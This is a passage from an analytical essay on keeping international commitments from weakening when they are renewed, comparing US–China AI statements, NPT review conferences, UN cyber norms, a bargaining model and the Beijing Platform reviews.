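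A single text might have been much weaker, though, because every government and company would have had to agree to every clause. Separate texts were probably the better choice for the companies' promises, despite their drawbacks. They worked less well for the ministers' threshold plan, because that plan depended on later summits taking it up.

### The United States and China without a joint text

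China and the United States gave separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each government issued its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, while the American account came largely from remarks Donald Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made to journalists the next day.

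| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) | "AI" throughout |
| Next exchange in the new dialogue (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control; no mention of military use |

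A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said of the name only that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The difference in wording could affect the scope of the channel. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers usually mean a system far more capable than any human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" as another name for AI, but also reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is worried about a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people. A future American official who wanted to use the channel less could claim that "SI incidents" had only ever meant incidents with the kind of system Wang describes, although the Chinese wording would not support that claim.

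Apart from the name, the two sentences on the channel are almost identical, which suggests that officials agreed on the wording together. They did not settle what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent spoke of alerts about serious incidents, which narrows the scope without defining it. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, the first government could treat this as an ordinary crime and say nothing without breaking its word.

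The subject of the dialogue is just as unsettled. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But in September, Trump had told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It is even hard to tell whether the November deadline was met. The presidents met that month, but neither published sentence on the dialogue specifies who has to attend an "exchange" or what it should produce.

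The accounts differ most on human control. The Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presents the sentence on AI as something Xi "said". Bessent described an agreement, but his description changed during a single interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general launched an operation and an AI system then picked its own targets, that would violate the first version but could comply with the second. Bessent added that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, an assurance that works like a spoken "without prejudice" clause.

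According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Trump separately announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump described the parties as "the two of us", meaning himself and Xi, which a later president could easily treat as a personal arrangement.

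The leaders agreed on a written text that day, a joint declaration with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) covers nuclear war, oil products and the International Criminal Court in four short paragraphs, but does not mention AI. Russia's participation may explain this, so the omission is only weak evidence that China and the United States could not agree on wording on AI between themselves.

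Xi and President Joe Biden had left a clearer record in Lima in November 2024. They did not sign a joint document either, but both governments published statements that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statements cover only one decision about one kind of weapon, and "control" is a stronger word than Bessent's "involved". An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved, but arguably not in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

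The 2026 understanding, as Bessent described it, covers far more weapons but requires less of the humans. Only one side has confirmed it. A diplomat who wants to hold both governments to a commitment would do better to cite the 2024 sentence, although it doesn't appear in Xinhua's September list or November report.

Leaving terms vague can be useful. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the earlier May summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with both sides claiming stability but meaning different things by it. Separate accounts can also converge. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September both sides' lists had "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". But nothing keeps such wording from changing, and in his November speech Bessent spoke of "balance and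 reciprocity".

In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, China and the United States set out their separate positions on Taiwan side by side in one joint document. Neither accepted the other's view, but each could later quote words that the other had agreed to publish. A joint text on AI could likewise use both names for the technology and record that they mean the same thing.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

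In the Seoul annex, the leaders listed steps that governments "may" take. One was "the sharing of information about models, including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". A government that shares nothing is consistent with this wording, so a later host could hardly make it weaker. A scoped version might read:

> Within 30 days of completing a pre-release test of a general-purpose AI model, each participant's AI safety institute will send the other participants' institutes a written summary of the model's measured ability to help carry out cyber attacks and make biological weapons. This commitment does not apply to models built solely for military or intelligence use. It does not affect any participant's position on export controls.

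The commitment applies to the institute, requires a summary that others can recognise when it arrives, and counts the 30 days from an event with a date. It still has gaps, since an institute that tests nothing has no obligation and "general-purpose" needs a definition. But if a later host replaced "within 30 days" with "in a timely manner", any reader could identify the change.

Some of the ten countries behind the annex would find this harder to sign than others. The United States would probably have the most difficulty, because it has most of the leading developers and would send many more summaries than it received. Its companies might also object to foreign governments learning what an unreleased model can do. Britain's institute has tested models with the cooperation of their developers, who might offer less access if the results went abroad. Germany and Italy had no national institute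 among the founding members of the network that followed Seoul, so they would have to set one up or name another body. Canada and Singapore have fewer frontier developers and would mostly receive information, so they could sign more easily.

China was not among the ten. If it asked to join, the United States could object that it would have to send a rival details of what its newest models could do in a cyber attack, and the clause on export controls would not remove that objection. The drafters could limit the exchange to test methods and leave out the results, which is close to what Bessent said he expected from the dialogue with China. More governments could sign that version, but an institute that found a dangerous ability in a new model would no longer have to tell the others.

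## Reaffirming earlier texts: the nuclear and cyber cases

Even a precise promise has to be restated in the next text, and diplomats usually do this by reusing agreed language. They have relied on this practice for decades in nuclear diplomacy and since 2015 in talks on cyberspace, with rather different results.

### Why negotiators reuse old wording

Delegates need time to clear new wording with their governments, but they usually already have instructions on a sentence repeated from the last meeting's text. At the May 2026 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in New York, the president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a revised draft on a Sunday evening. The next morning the Chinese delegate could offer only preliminary comments because he was still waiting for instructions, according to an automatic transcript from the United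 Nations (2026).

Reusing old wording also puts the burden of justification on any delegation that objects. A delegation can oppose a new sentence just by saying it dislikes it, but if the sentence comes from an earlier consensus text, the delegation has to explain why its government no longer accepts what it accepted before. That can be embarrassing, though it may not embarrass a new government.

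How strongly a new text supports an old promise depends largely on the verb. Suppose governments once promised to have frontier models tested before release. If they later "note" the promise, they acknowledge that it exists but take no position on it. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" and "notes" express neither approval nor disapproval. If governments "recall" the promise, they refer back to it, often as the basis for a further request, without stating that it still holds. If they "reaffirm" it, they state that it still holds, which comes close to making the promise again. Verbs such as "welcome" and "endorse" express degrees of approval and suit other people's work better than one's own promises.

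The words after the verb matter just as much. In the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's working paper *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), twelve states proposed to "reaffirm the importance of" fully implementing the treaty's disarmament article. A government can agree that implementation is important while disputing what it involves. The opening sentence of the Paris Declaration on AI has the same weakness.

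Governments can "recall" an earlier pledge without retreating from it. The twelve states, which include Japan, Germany and Mexico, also used the word for a pledge from 2000 to eliminate nuclear weapons. They had already stated that past commitments "remain valid and should be implemented in full", so using "recall" conceded little. Without that statement, a reader couldn't tell whether the governments still stood by the pledge or were only describing what happened in 2000.

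### Quoting and paraphrasing

At the 2026 conference, several delegates wanted a paragraph about the right to peaceful nuclear energy to mention more of the treaty's conditions, such as the article on inspections. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the Egyptian delegate, speaking for the Arab Group, pointing out that the paragraph was the exact text of Article IV.1, so there was little room to reframe it. The Philippines and Brazil made the same point, and the Russian delegate said of the neighbouring paragraph that anyone who wanted additions might have to revise the treaty itself.

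This defence works only for quoted text. A paraphrase involves choices about what to stress and what to leave out, so any delegation can propose one it thinks is better. Quotation also makes small changes easier to detect. Japan noticed that a paragraph on inspections no longer matched the text agreed in 2000 and asked the president to restore the earlier version. The Dutch delegate found such arguments less persuasive, saying that if delegates could only repeat the treaty, they would have finished in the first week.

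Quotation works less well when the parties have several old texts to choose from. On peaceful energy, Japan could cite the documents of 1995 and 2010, in which the parties had added articles to the conditions in Article IV. The parties also had more than one text to cite on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. In 2010 they had expressed concern about the consequences of "any use", but the preamble to the treaty speaks only of "nuclear war". The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that France objected to the broader references as out of line with the preamble. The last draft used "nuclear war". The Arab Group had already warned of a "retrogression" on 18 May, when the draft still said "any use" but left out the concern expressed in 2010. The change to "nuclear war" moved the text further from the 2010 wording, but the phrase was older and came from the treaty itself.

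Agreed language can also limit how far a text goes. One paragraph of the 2026 draft tied the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency to nuclear disarmament in particular. Russia proposed applying them to treaty obligations in general. This would have diluted the draft, but it would also have brought the sentence back almost word for word to what all the parties had accepted in 2010.

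### The nuclear commitments from 1995 to 2010

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Most of them promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) promise in Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. The treaty is binding, but Article VI contains no timetable or list of measures. The parties try to agree on these at review conferences, normally every five years. Most governments regard the resulting documents as political commitments.

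In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it and for how long. They extended it indefinitely, as part of a package with a decision on stronger reviews, a set of principles and objectives for disarmament, and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. States without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire, so the value of what they received in return depended on whether later conferences upheld the rest of the package.

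Five years later the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely. Other steps were tied to particular treaties. They included the early entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) and the preservation of the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences.

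By the next conference, in 2005, the United States had withdrawn from the missile defence treaty and opposed ratifying the test ban. Its officials had also said that they no longer supported all 13 steps. In the dispute over the agenda, Egypt and other states wanted the review to take account of the 2000 document, and the United States refused to have it named. The conference opened on 2 May but adopted an agenda only on 11 May, with a separate statement by the conference president that referred vaguely to the decisions of previous conferences. It ended without a substantive document. Keeping the 13 steps out of the agenda made it much harder for other states to review them, so the United States did not need to propose repealing them.

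In 2009, President Barack Obama took office and announced that the United States would seek a world without nuclear weapons. A preparatory meeting that year then settled an agenda that named the 2000 document. The 2010 final document reaffirmed both the "unequivocal undertaking" and the "continued validity" of the practical steps, and the parties added a plan of 64 actions. They could still quote the 2000 text after ten years of dispute, but reaffirming it couldn't restore everything in it, since the missile defence treaty no longer existed.

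The agenda has since become a modest safeguard. Under the agenda item for the 2026 review, the parties are to take the texts of 1995, 2000 and 2010 "into account" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The wording is weak, but the parties' preparatory committee settled it a year ahead, so no delegation had to win the 2005 argument again in the first week.

### From "reaffirm" to "recall" in 2026

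The parties to the NPT have not adopted a substantive outcome document since 2010. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction (Acheson, *2015 NPT Review Conference outcome is the Humanitarian Pledge*, 2015). In 2022 Russia blocked a 35-page draft over its wording on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review* (2022).

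For 2026, Viet, the president, tried to leave more time for negotiation. He circulated a zero draft on 6 May, midway through the second week, whereas delegates in 2022 did not receive a comparable text until the final week. He followed it with revisions on 13 and 17 May, then invited comments on the 17 May version paragraph by paragraph. Elbahtimy (2026), reporting from New York in *The Clock Ticks Down*, writes that delegates had not finished the preamble after two full sessions. The talks then moved behind closed doors.

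The next revision had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the president urged delegations not to reopen or "improve" it. In a United Nations transcript (2026), Viet asks them to consider accepting each paragraph unless it contained something they absolutely could not accept. The last draft appeared around midnight before the closing day, 22 May.

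During these two weeks the commitments in the text became steadily weaker. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 were "no longer reaffirmed" in the draft of 21 May, only "recalled".

| Subject | Zero draft (6 May) | Second revision (17 May) | Third revision (21 May) | Last draft (22 May) |
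|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Validity reaffirmed | Validity reaffirmed, but elimination pledge only recalled | Recalled, according to Rauf | Accounts conflict |
| Humanitarian harm | From "any use" of nuclear weapons | From "any use" | From "nuclear war", according to Rauf | From nuclear war |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Included | Included | Absent | Absent |
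| US–Russian arms limits | Call for a successor treaty | Call to keep the expired limits | Absent | Absent |
| Iran | Concerns about its nuclear programme and about attacks on its facilities | Support for a diplomatic solution | Iran "can never" acquire nuclear weapons | Same sentence, in brackets |

The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) quotes the zero draft as reaffirming "the validity of all existing commitments undertaken", including those of the three earlier conferences. Most states welcomed this. At a preparatory meeting in 2019, the United States had objected to reaffirming past commitments.

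The first downgrade had appeared in the draft by 17 May and affected the most important pledge, the undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals. Egypt's comments for the Arab Group in the United Nations transcript show that one paragraph of the draft still reaffirmed the validity of existing commitments, but another only recalled this undertaking. The group asked the president to "reaffirm and not only recall" it, as the parties had done in 2010, to avoid any impression of a weaker commitment.

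The evidence for the wider change is less consistent. On the day the conference ended, the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) said that the last draft "reaffirms" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. The association's director repeated this in an editorial, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026). Neither he nor Rauf quotes the sentence itself. Rauf's article is angry, but he was writing specifically about the verb, after comparing the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph, and the UN's account also includes several of the other deletions he lists. Kimball was summing up the whole document and may have used "reaffirm" loosely. The verb probably did change, although the case is weaker than for the elimination pledge.

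Other verbs also became weaker. Rauf found that "urge" had become "call on". Elbahtimy noticed that the nuclear-weapon states had earlier been urged to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", but were now only to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce risks. The passage on keeping human control over nuclear weapons disappeared entirely. It would have given all parties a statement close to the one the American and Chinese presidents made in Lima in 2024.

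Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments. Nuclear testing was a partial exception. The first revision added a phrase about upholding the "norm against nuclear testing". Russia found the term too abstract, and Rauf reports that the phrase was missing from the last draft. Support for the test ban treaty, which earlier conferences had agreed by consensus, stayed in despite American opposition. This suggests that the older language was easier to defend, but the treaty also had 178 ratifications behind it, and the elimination pledge fared worse despite its own long history.

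### What blocked consensus

A disagreement over Iran ended the conference. Paragraph 15 of the last draft contained the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to be named in this way and objected that the conference president had removed earlier language on American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

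*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the paragraph was the only one still in brackets. Viet could have put a version of the text to the conference and made one side object in public, but he decided against it. He said afterwards that no single state had blocked consensus, because he had seen that no consensus existed and had not put the document forward. He called the Iran wording "a very important reason" for the failure but also mentioned difficulties with other sections.

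The same thing happened in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Each time, the immediate dispute was about a regional conflict, and the renewal of the old disarmament commitments failed with the rest of the document. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, Russia was not the only nuclear-weapon state to resist clear commitments in 2022. But a government that wanted to avoid reaffirming the steps of 2000 did not have to oppose them, because another dispute blocked the whole document.

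Negotiators could reduce this risk by putting the reaffirmation in a separate decision, as they did with the parts of the 1995 package. On the last afternoon of the 2026 review conference, the United States tried something similar for the paragraphs on the review process. Japan supported this, but Russia and China refused to take one part out of the package, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A separate decision on past commitments would probably need to come much earlier, before delegations start holding back parts of the text to trade for others. Even then, the nuclear-weapon states might want something in return.

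### What the nuclear commitments lost

Failing to reaffirm a commitment doesn't cancel it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed after the 2026 conference that the legal obligations under the treaty remained. The political commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 also stand, in the sense that the parties have never agreed to withdraw them. After the failure of 2022, the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American campaign group, concluded that very little had been lost in terms of a concrete disarmament programme, and that the real problem was that the five states had not carried out what they had already agreed (LCNP, 2022).

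That assessment is fair for a single conference, especially one with a weak draft, but the losses grow with each failure, partly because the latest agreed reaffirmation gets older. It will be 21 years old when the parties hold their next review conference in 2031, and a diplomat who cites it then will be quoting governments that mostly left office long ago.

The parties have also been unable to adapt the commitments to events. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Early drafts that year included a response to the expiry, but the parties adopted none of them, so their latest agreed text still dates from the month after the two countries signed New START and does not address its expiry.

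Repeated failure has made it easier to dispute what the original bargain was. Rauf quotes the American delegation as saying in its closing statement, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ...". France and Russia objected that calls for urgent disarmament ignored the strategic situation. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, according to the United Nations summary record, a delegate argued that states cannot disregard disarmament commitments "on the pretext of political and security factors". The delegate could have used a recent reaffirmation to show that the nuclear-weapon states had accepted the commitments under present conditions, though this would not have settled the argument.

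Some governments stopped waiting, and in 2015 more than 100 states backed a Humanitarian Pledge to work for a prohibition on nuclear weapons. Two years later, 122 states adopted a treaty prohibiting them. It now has 99 parties, according to Rauf, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states has joined. The supporters got much stronger wording but not the participation of the countries whose weapons it concerned. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models involves a similar trade-off, since no developer signed it.

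### The eleven cyber norms

Governments had more success with a list of norms for their behaviour in cyberspace. In 2015 one of several UN groups of governmental experts on information technology security agreed on a report with eleven voluntary, non-binding norms. The group had 20 members, including experts from the United States, Russia and China. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. Others concern helping states under attack, reporting software vulnerabilities, and not harming computer emergency response teams.

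Twenty experts could not commit the whole UN, but in December 2015 the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote, calling on all member states to be guided by the experts' report. G20 leaders had supported norms of this kind a month earlier. The list therefore had support from bodies that would continue to exist whatever happened to the next group of experts.

The next group produced no report because in June 2017 its 25 members could not agree on how international law applies to cyber operations, particularly the rules on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict. But the dispute was not mainly about the eleven norms on the 2015 list, and states could go on using them without the group's approval. In 2018 ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations subscribed in principle to all eleven.

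A more direct threat came later that year, when Russia sponsored a resolution that set up a working group open to all UN members and included Russia's own version of the list. Resolution 73/27 contained thirteen items instead of eleven. Its drafters presented them as coming from the expert reports, which was largely true, but they had moved and combined passages. For example, they took a sentence saying that accusations against states "should be substantiated" from the 2015 report's chapter on international law and put it in the list of norms. This change suited governments accused of cyber attacks, including Russia.

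The United States and its allies objected that the resolution was selective, but the General Assembly adopted it by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. It also adopted an American resolution that set up another small group of experts. For a time there were two processes and two lists, and a delegation could have chosen whichever it preferred.

The two groups ended up supporting the same framework. In March 2021 the open working group adopted a report by consensus that built on the earlier expert reports. Two months later the experts reaffirmed the eleven norms. They reproduced each norm's 2015 wording and put their explanations underneath, so readers could tell old text from new. In December the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution that called on states to be guided by both reports, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The thirteen-item version was never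 formally repealed, but the later consensus reports went back to the eleven.

A second open working group finished its work in July 2025. Its members again adopted a report by consensus and reaffirmed the framework. They also agreed to replace the series of temporary groups with a permanent body, called the Global Mechanism, which was to hold its first organisational session by March 2026. They could not agree on a proposed checklist for putting the norms into practice, so they left it to later talks.

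### Why the cyber list survived a failed round

The 13 steps on nuclear disarmament, like the cyber norms, survived a failed conference, coming back in 2010 after the failure in 2005. Governments renewed the cyber list within four years of the 2017 failure and again in 2025, while the nuclear conferences have failed three times in a row.

The list of cyber norms survived partly because the General Assembly had endorsed it separately before the next negotiation began, so the experts who met in 2017 could damage only their own report. No wider body had endorsed the Seoul ministers' plan for AI thresholds before the Paris summit left it out.

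Rivalry also helped. Russia and the United States each wanted their own process to be seen as the legitimate successor to the 2015 report, so each had a reason to cite it. Even the altered list of 2018 drew its authority from the original. The nuclear-weapon states have less reason to compete for ownership of the 13 steps, because they would have to do most of the work.

This difference in how much the commitments demand is probably the most important reason. The cyber norms apply to every state in the same way and set no deadlines. A government can accept the norm on critical infrastructure and still deny taking part in an attack, because outsiders often have trouble proving who was responsible without revealing secret intelligence. A nuclear-weapon state can't plausibly deny that it still has an arsenal. If governments had made the cyber norms as demanding as the elimination pledge, for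 instance by requiring states to disband their offensive cyber units, the list might well have failed in 2017 or never existed.

AI commitments fall somewhere between the nuclear and cyber cases. Developers can easily reaffirm a promise to publish a safety framework, and outsiders can check whether they have kept it. But a promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk could cost a developer a great deal of money, so the developer's support for the old wording is likely to weaken just when the promise starts to apply.

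### Reaffirmed words and falling compliance

One objection to reaffirming texts is that governments can ignore them even when diplomats keep the wording intact, and the cyber norms are an example. The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, which Russia denied. In 2024 American agencies reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had gained access to American infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis, which China denies. Russia and China both joined the consensus reaffirming the norms in 2021 and 2025.

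The nuclear record is similar. The five nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their undertaking to eliminate their arsenals in 2010, and all five are now modernising them, as Rauf describes. Kimball, summarising the 2026 conference, writes that rhetorical support for the treaty remains strong but follow-through has been weak. Reaffirmation may even weaken follow-through if governments can present agreement on a text as progress and face fewer questions about what they have done since the last one.

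Still, reaffirmed wording is useful when a government breaks a promise. In May 2022 the European Union accused Russia of a cyber attack on a satellite network an hour before the invasion of Ukraine. It described such behaviour as contrary to expectations set by all UN members, including Russia. The EU could include Russia because it had joined the consensus reaffirming the norms the year before. Without that reaffirmation, Russia could have answered that the norms were the work of 20 experts in 2015. There is no good way of knowing whether this deterred another attack.

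The protection also weakens if a promise goes unfulfilled for too long, and eventually another reaffirmation mainly reminds people that nothing has happened. A group of non-governmental organisations insisted in a joint statement published by IFOR (2022), a peace organisation, that past NPT commitments still applied, but warned that they would carry less weight the longer governments left them unfulfilled.

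One remedy is to ask governments to account for a commitment when they reaffirm it. The third revision of the 2026 nuclear text would have set aside one session for each nuclear-weapon state at every review conference, with written questions from the other parties about its national report. The last draft limited these sessions to the next review cycle, placed them in a "private plenary" and dropped the requirement for interactive discussion. An AI summit could ask each company that reaffirms the Seoul commitments to state which ones it has met and which it has changed since 2024. Some companies would refuse to sign on those terms, so it may be better to accept a plain reaffirmation from all of them at the first renewal. By the second or third, answers from fewer companies would be more useful than a plain reaffirmation from all of them.

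## Voting rules, and what happens when no text is agreed

A delegation that wants an earlier commitment reaffirmed has to get a new text adopted. How much it must concede to do so depends on the meeting's decision rule and on the default outcome (what remains in place if the meeting agrees on nothing).

### Who can block a text

Most summits and many UN bodies adopt texts by consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the text passes. Strict unanimity would require every state to vote yes, but under consensus a government can stay silent and then read out a statement rejecting many of the text's paragraphs. The UN General Assembly and its commissions can also decide by majority vote, though they often try for consensus first.

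Under a silence procedure, the chair sends out a final text, which passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The General Assembly relied on this in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person. That June, Britain objected on behalf of six countries, including India and the United States, to the phrase "shared vision for a common future" in a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. They thought it echoed a Chinese Communist Party slogan, and the final declaration did not include the phrase.

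A host can avoid vetoes by publishing a chair's summary in its own name, as Britain did at Bletchley, or by inviting endorsements of a finished text.

| Rule | Who can block the text | How it tends to get weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any participant | Other delegations soften a passage to head off an objection |
| Majority vote | Enough states to deny it a majority | Drafters soften it to win over undecided states |
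| Silence procedure | Any participant that objects in time | The chair rewrites the passage for the objector |
| Chair's summary | Only the chair | Later hosts treat it as one government's opinion |
| Open endorsement | Nobody, but anyone can decline to sign | The host softens it in advance to attract signatures |

Majority voting suits AI less well than many other subjects, even though it looks like the best protection on this list. A few countries are home to nearly all the developers of frontier models. A large majority could adopt a strict text over those countries' objections, but the companies that would have to change their behaviour would then answer to governments that had voted against it.

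### A model with three states

A small model helps separate the effect of the decision rule from that of the default outcome. Suppose every possible text has a score from 0 (empty) to 10 (strict). State A's ideal text scores 8, state B's 6 and state C's 3, and each state likes a text less the further it is from its ideal. The existing text scores 6.

If the existing text stands unless all three states agree to change it, it stays at 6 however often they meet. A would like a stricter text and C a weaker one, but in each case the other two states refuse.

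Now suppose that each meeting needs a new text and that failure leaves the states with none. They then have to compare any proposal with having no text. For A and B, having no text is as bad as a text 6 points from their ideal, but for C it is only as bad as a text 2 points away.

| State | Ideal text | Distance at which no text is just as good | Texts it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 points | 2 to 10 |
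| B | 6 | 6 points | 0 to 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 points | 1 to 5 |

Only texts between 2 and 5 are acceptable to all three states. The old text, at 6, is 3 points from C's ideal, so C would prefer no agreement. Any new text they agree on must therefore be at least one point weaker than the old one, even though no state has changed its preferences and two of the three want the old text or something stricter.

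The text can end up anywhere between 2 and 5, depending partly on who drafts it. If A or B is the host and can present a final draft that the others can only accept or reject, it will propose 5. If C is the host, it will propose 3 and the others will accept. A reluctant host can therefore weaken the text by another two points.

How much each state minds failure matters as much as what it wants. If having no text were as bad for C as a text 3 points from its ideal, C would accept anything up to 6, and the old text could survive. Supporters therefore have a reason to attach something C wants to the agreement. They also gain if they need a text less. If A minded failure only as much as a text 3 points from its ideal, it would refuse anything below 5, and C could not get a lower text even as host. But if A became any harder to satisfy, no text would be agreed.

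Under majority rule, with everyone free to propose amendments, a text with a strictness of 6 beats any other, because A and B outvote C on anything weaker and B and C outvote A on anything stricter. Under open endorsement, A and B can also keep the 6, but C will not sign it. They could instead offer a 5, which all three would sign. If most of the leading developers are in C and C carries out the 5, that text may well reduce more risk than a 6 that C ignores.

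The model takes its main idea from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), by the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. In the paper, an official proposes a public budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fixed fallback budget applies. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the further the official can push the budget from what they want. The voters decide by majority, whereas here every state has a veto, but in both models voters or states accept a proposal they dislike because the fallback is worse.

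Because the numbers are invented, we can use the model to illustrate how a default outcome might weaken a text, but not to estimate by how much. A single score also can't capture a text that becomes more precise on testing but vaguer on thresholds, or the concessions negotiators trade between subjects. The model also leaves out that negotiators bluff about what they would accept and think about the next meeting as well as this one.

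The two defaults are also less distinct in practice. After a meeting fails, governments can keep citing the previous text, as with the nuclear pledges, but it gradually loses authority. Most real summits therefore fall somewhere between a text that stands until everyone agrees to change it and one that lapses when the next meeting opens.

### Reviewing the Beijing Platform without renegotiating it

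In 1995 governments at a UN conference in Beijing adopted the Platform for Action, a non-binding programme of about 150 pages on women's rights. It covers 12 subjects, including poverty, health, violence and political power. Governments have reviewed it every five years since, mostly in the UN Commission on the Status of Women, which has 45 elected member states.

The General Assembly held the first of these reviews in June 2000. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–10 June 2000* (2000), the review was to assess successes, failures and obstacles and was "not intended to renegotiate existing arrangements". The 1995 Platform would therefore stay as it was if delegates agreed on nothing new.

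Delegates still argued almost all night for the last three days. They often settled a dispute by citing a numbered paragraph of the 1995 Platform, which meant neither side had to accept a new description of what it had agreed to in Beijing. On health, for example, they replaced a more general reference to sexual and reproductive rights with those rights "as contained in paragraphs 94 and 95" of the Platform. On unsafe abortion, they cited two of the Platform's subparagraphs and recorded that governments had not fully implemented them.

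This method did not work where the Platform had no wording to return to. The Platform does not mention sexual orientation, and delegates who wanted the 2000 text to include it had to settle for "other status" at the end of a list of barriers that women face. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates did add some new wording, with the first references to honour crimes and forced marriages.

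The Assembly's president, Theo-Ben Gurirab, pointed to "no backward movement" from the Beijing language, according to United Nations (2000). Guttmacher Policy Review's headline, *No Setbacks Suffered, Few Gains Made During Beijing Platform Review*, was less positive. It fairly describes what this default tends to produce, because a rule that lets each side protect the old text also lets each side hold up improvements.

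### The American amendment of 2005

For the tenth anniversary, the Commission prepared a one-page declaration reaffirming the Platform. The Sun Journal (2005) reported that the United States proposed an amendment under which governments would have reaffirmed the Platform while stating that it created no new international human rights and did "not include the right to abortion". The amendment would have attached an official interpretation to the 1995 text without changing its wording.

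On Thursday, 3 March, the American ambassador, Ellen Sauerbrey, dropped the part of the amendment about abortion but kept the part about new human rights. Taipei Times (2005) reported that the European Union, the African Union, the South American trade bloc Mercosur and others opposed any amendment. They could risk losing the one-page declaration because the Platform would have stayed in place without it. The next morning the United States withdrew the rest of the amendment, to applause from delegates, according to Scoop's *UN Women's Rights Text Adopted After US Withdraws Proposed Amendment On Abortion*. The Commission adopted the declaration that afternoon.

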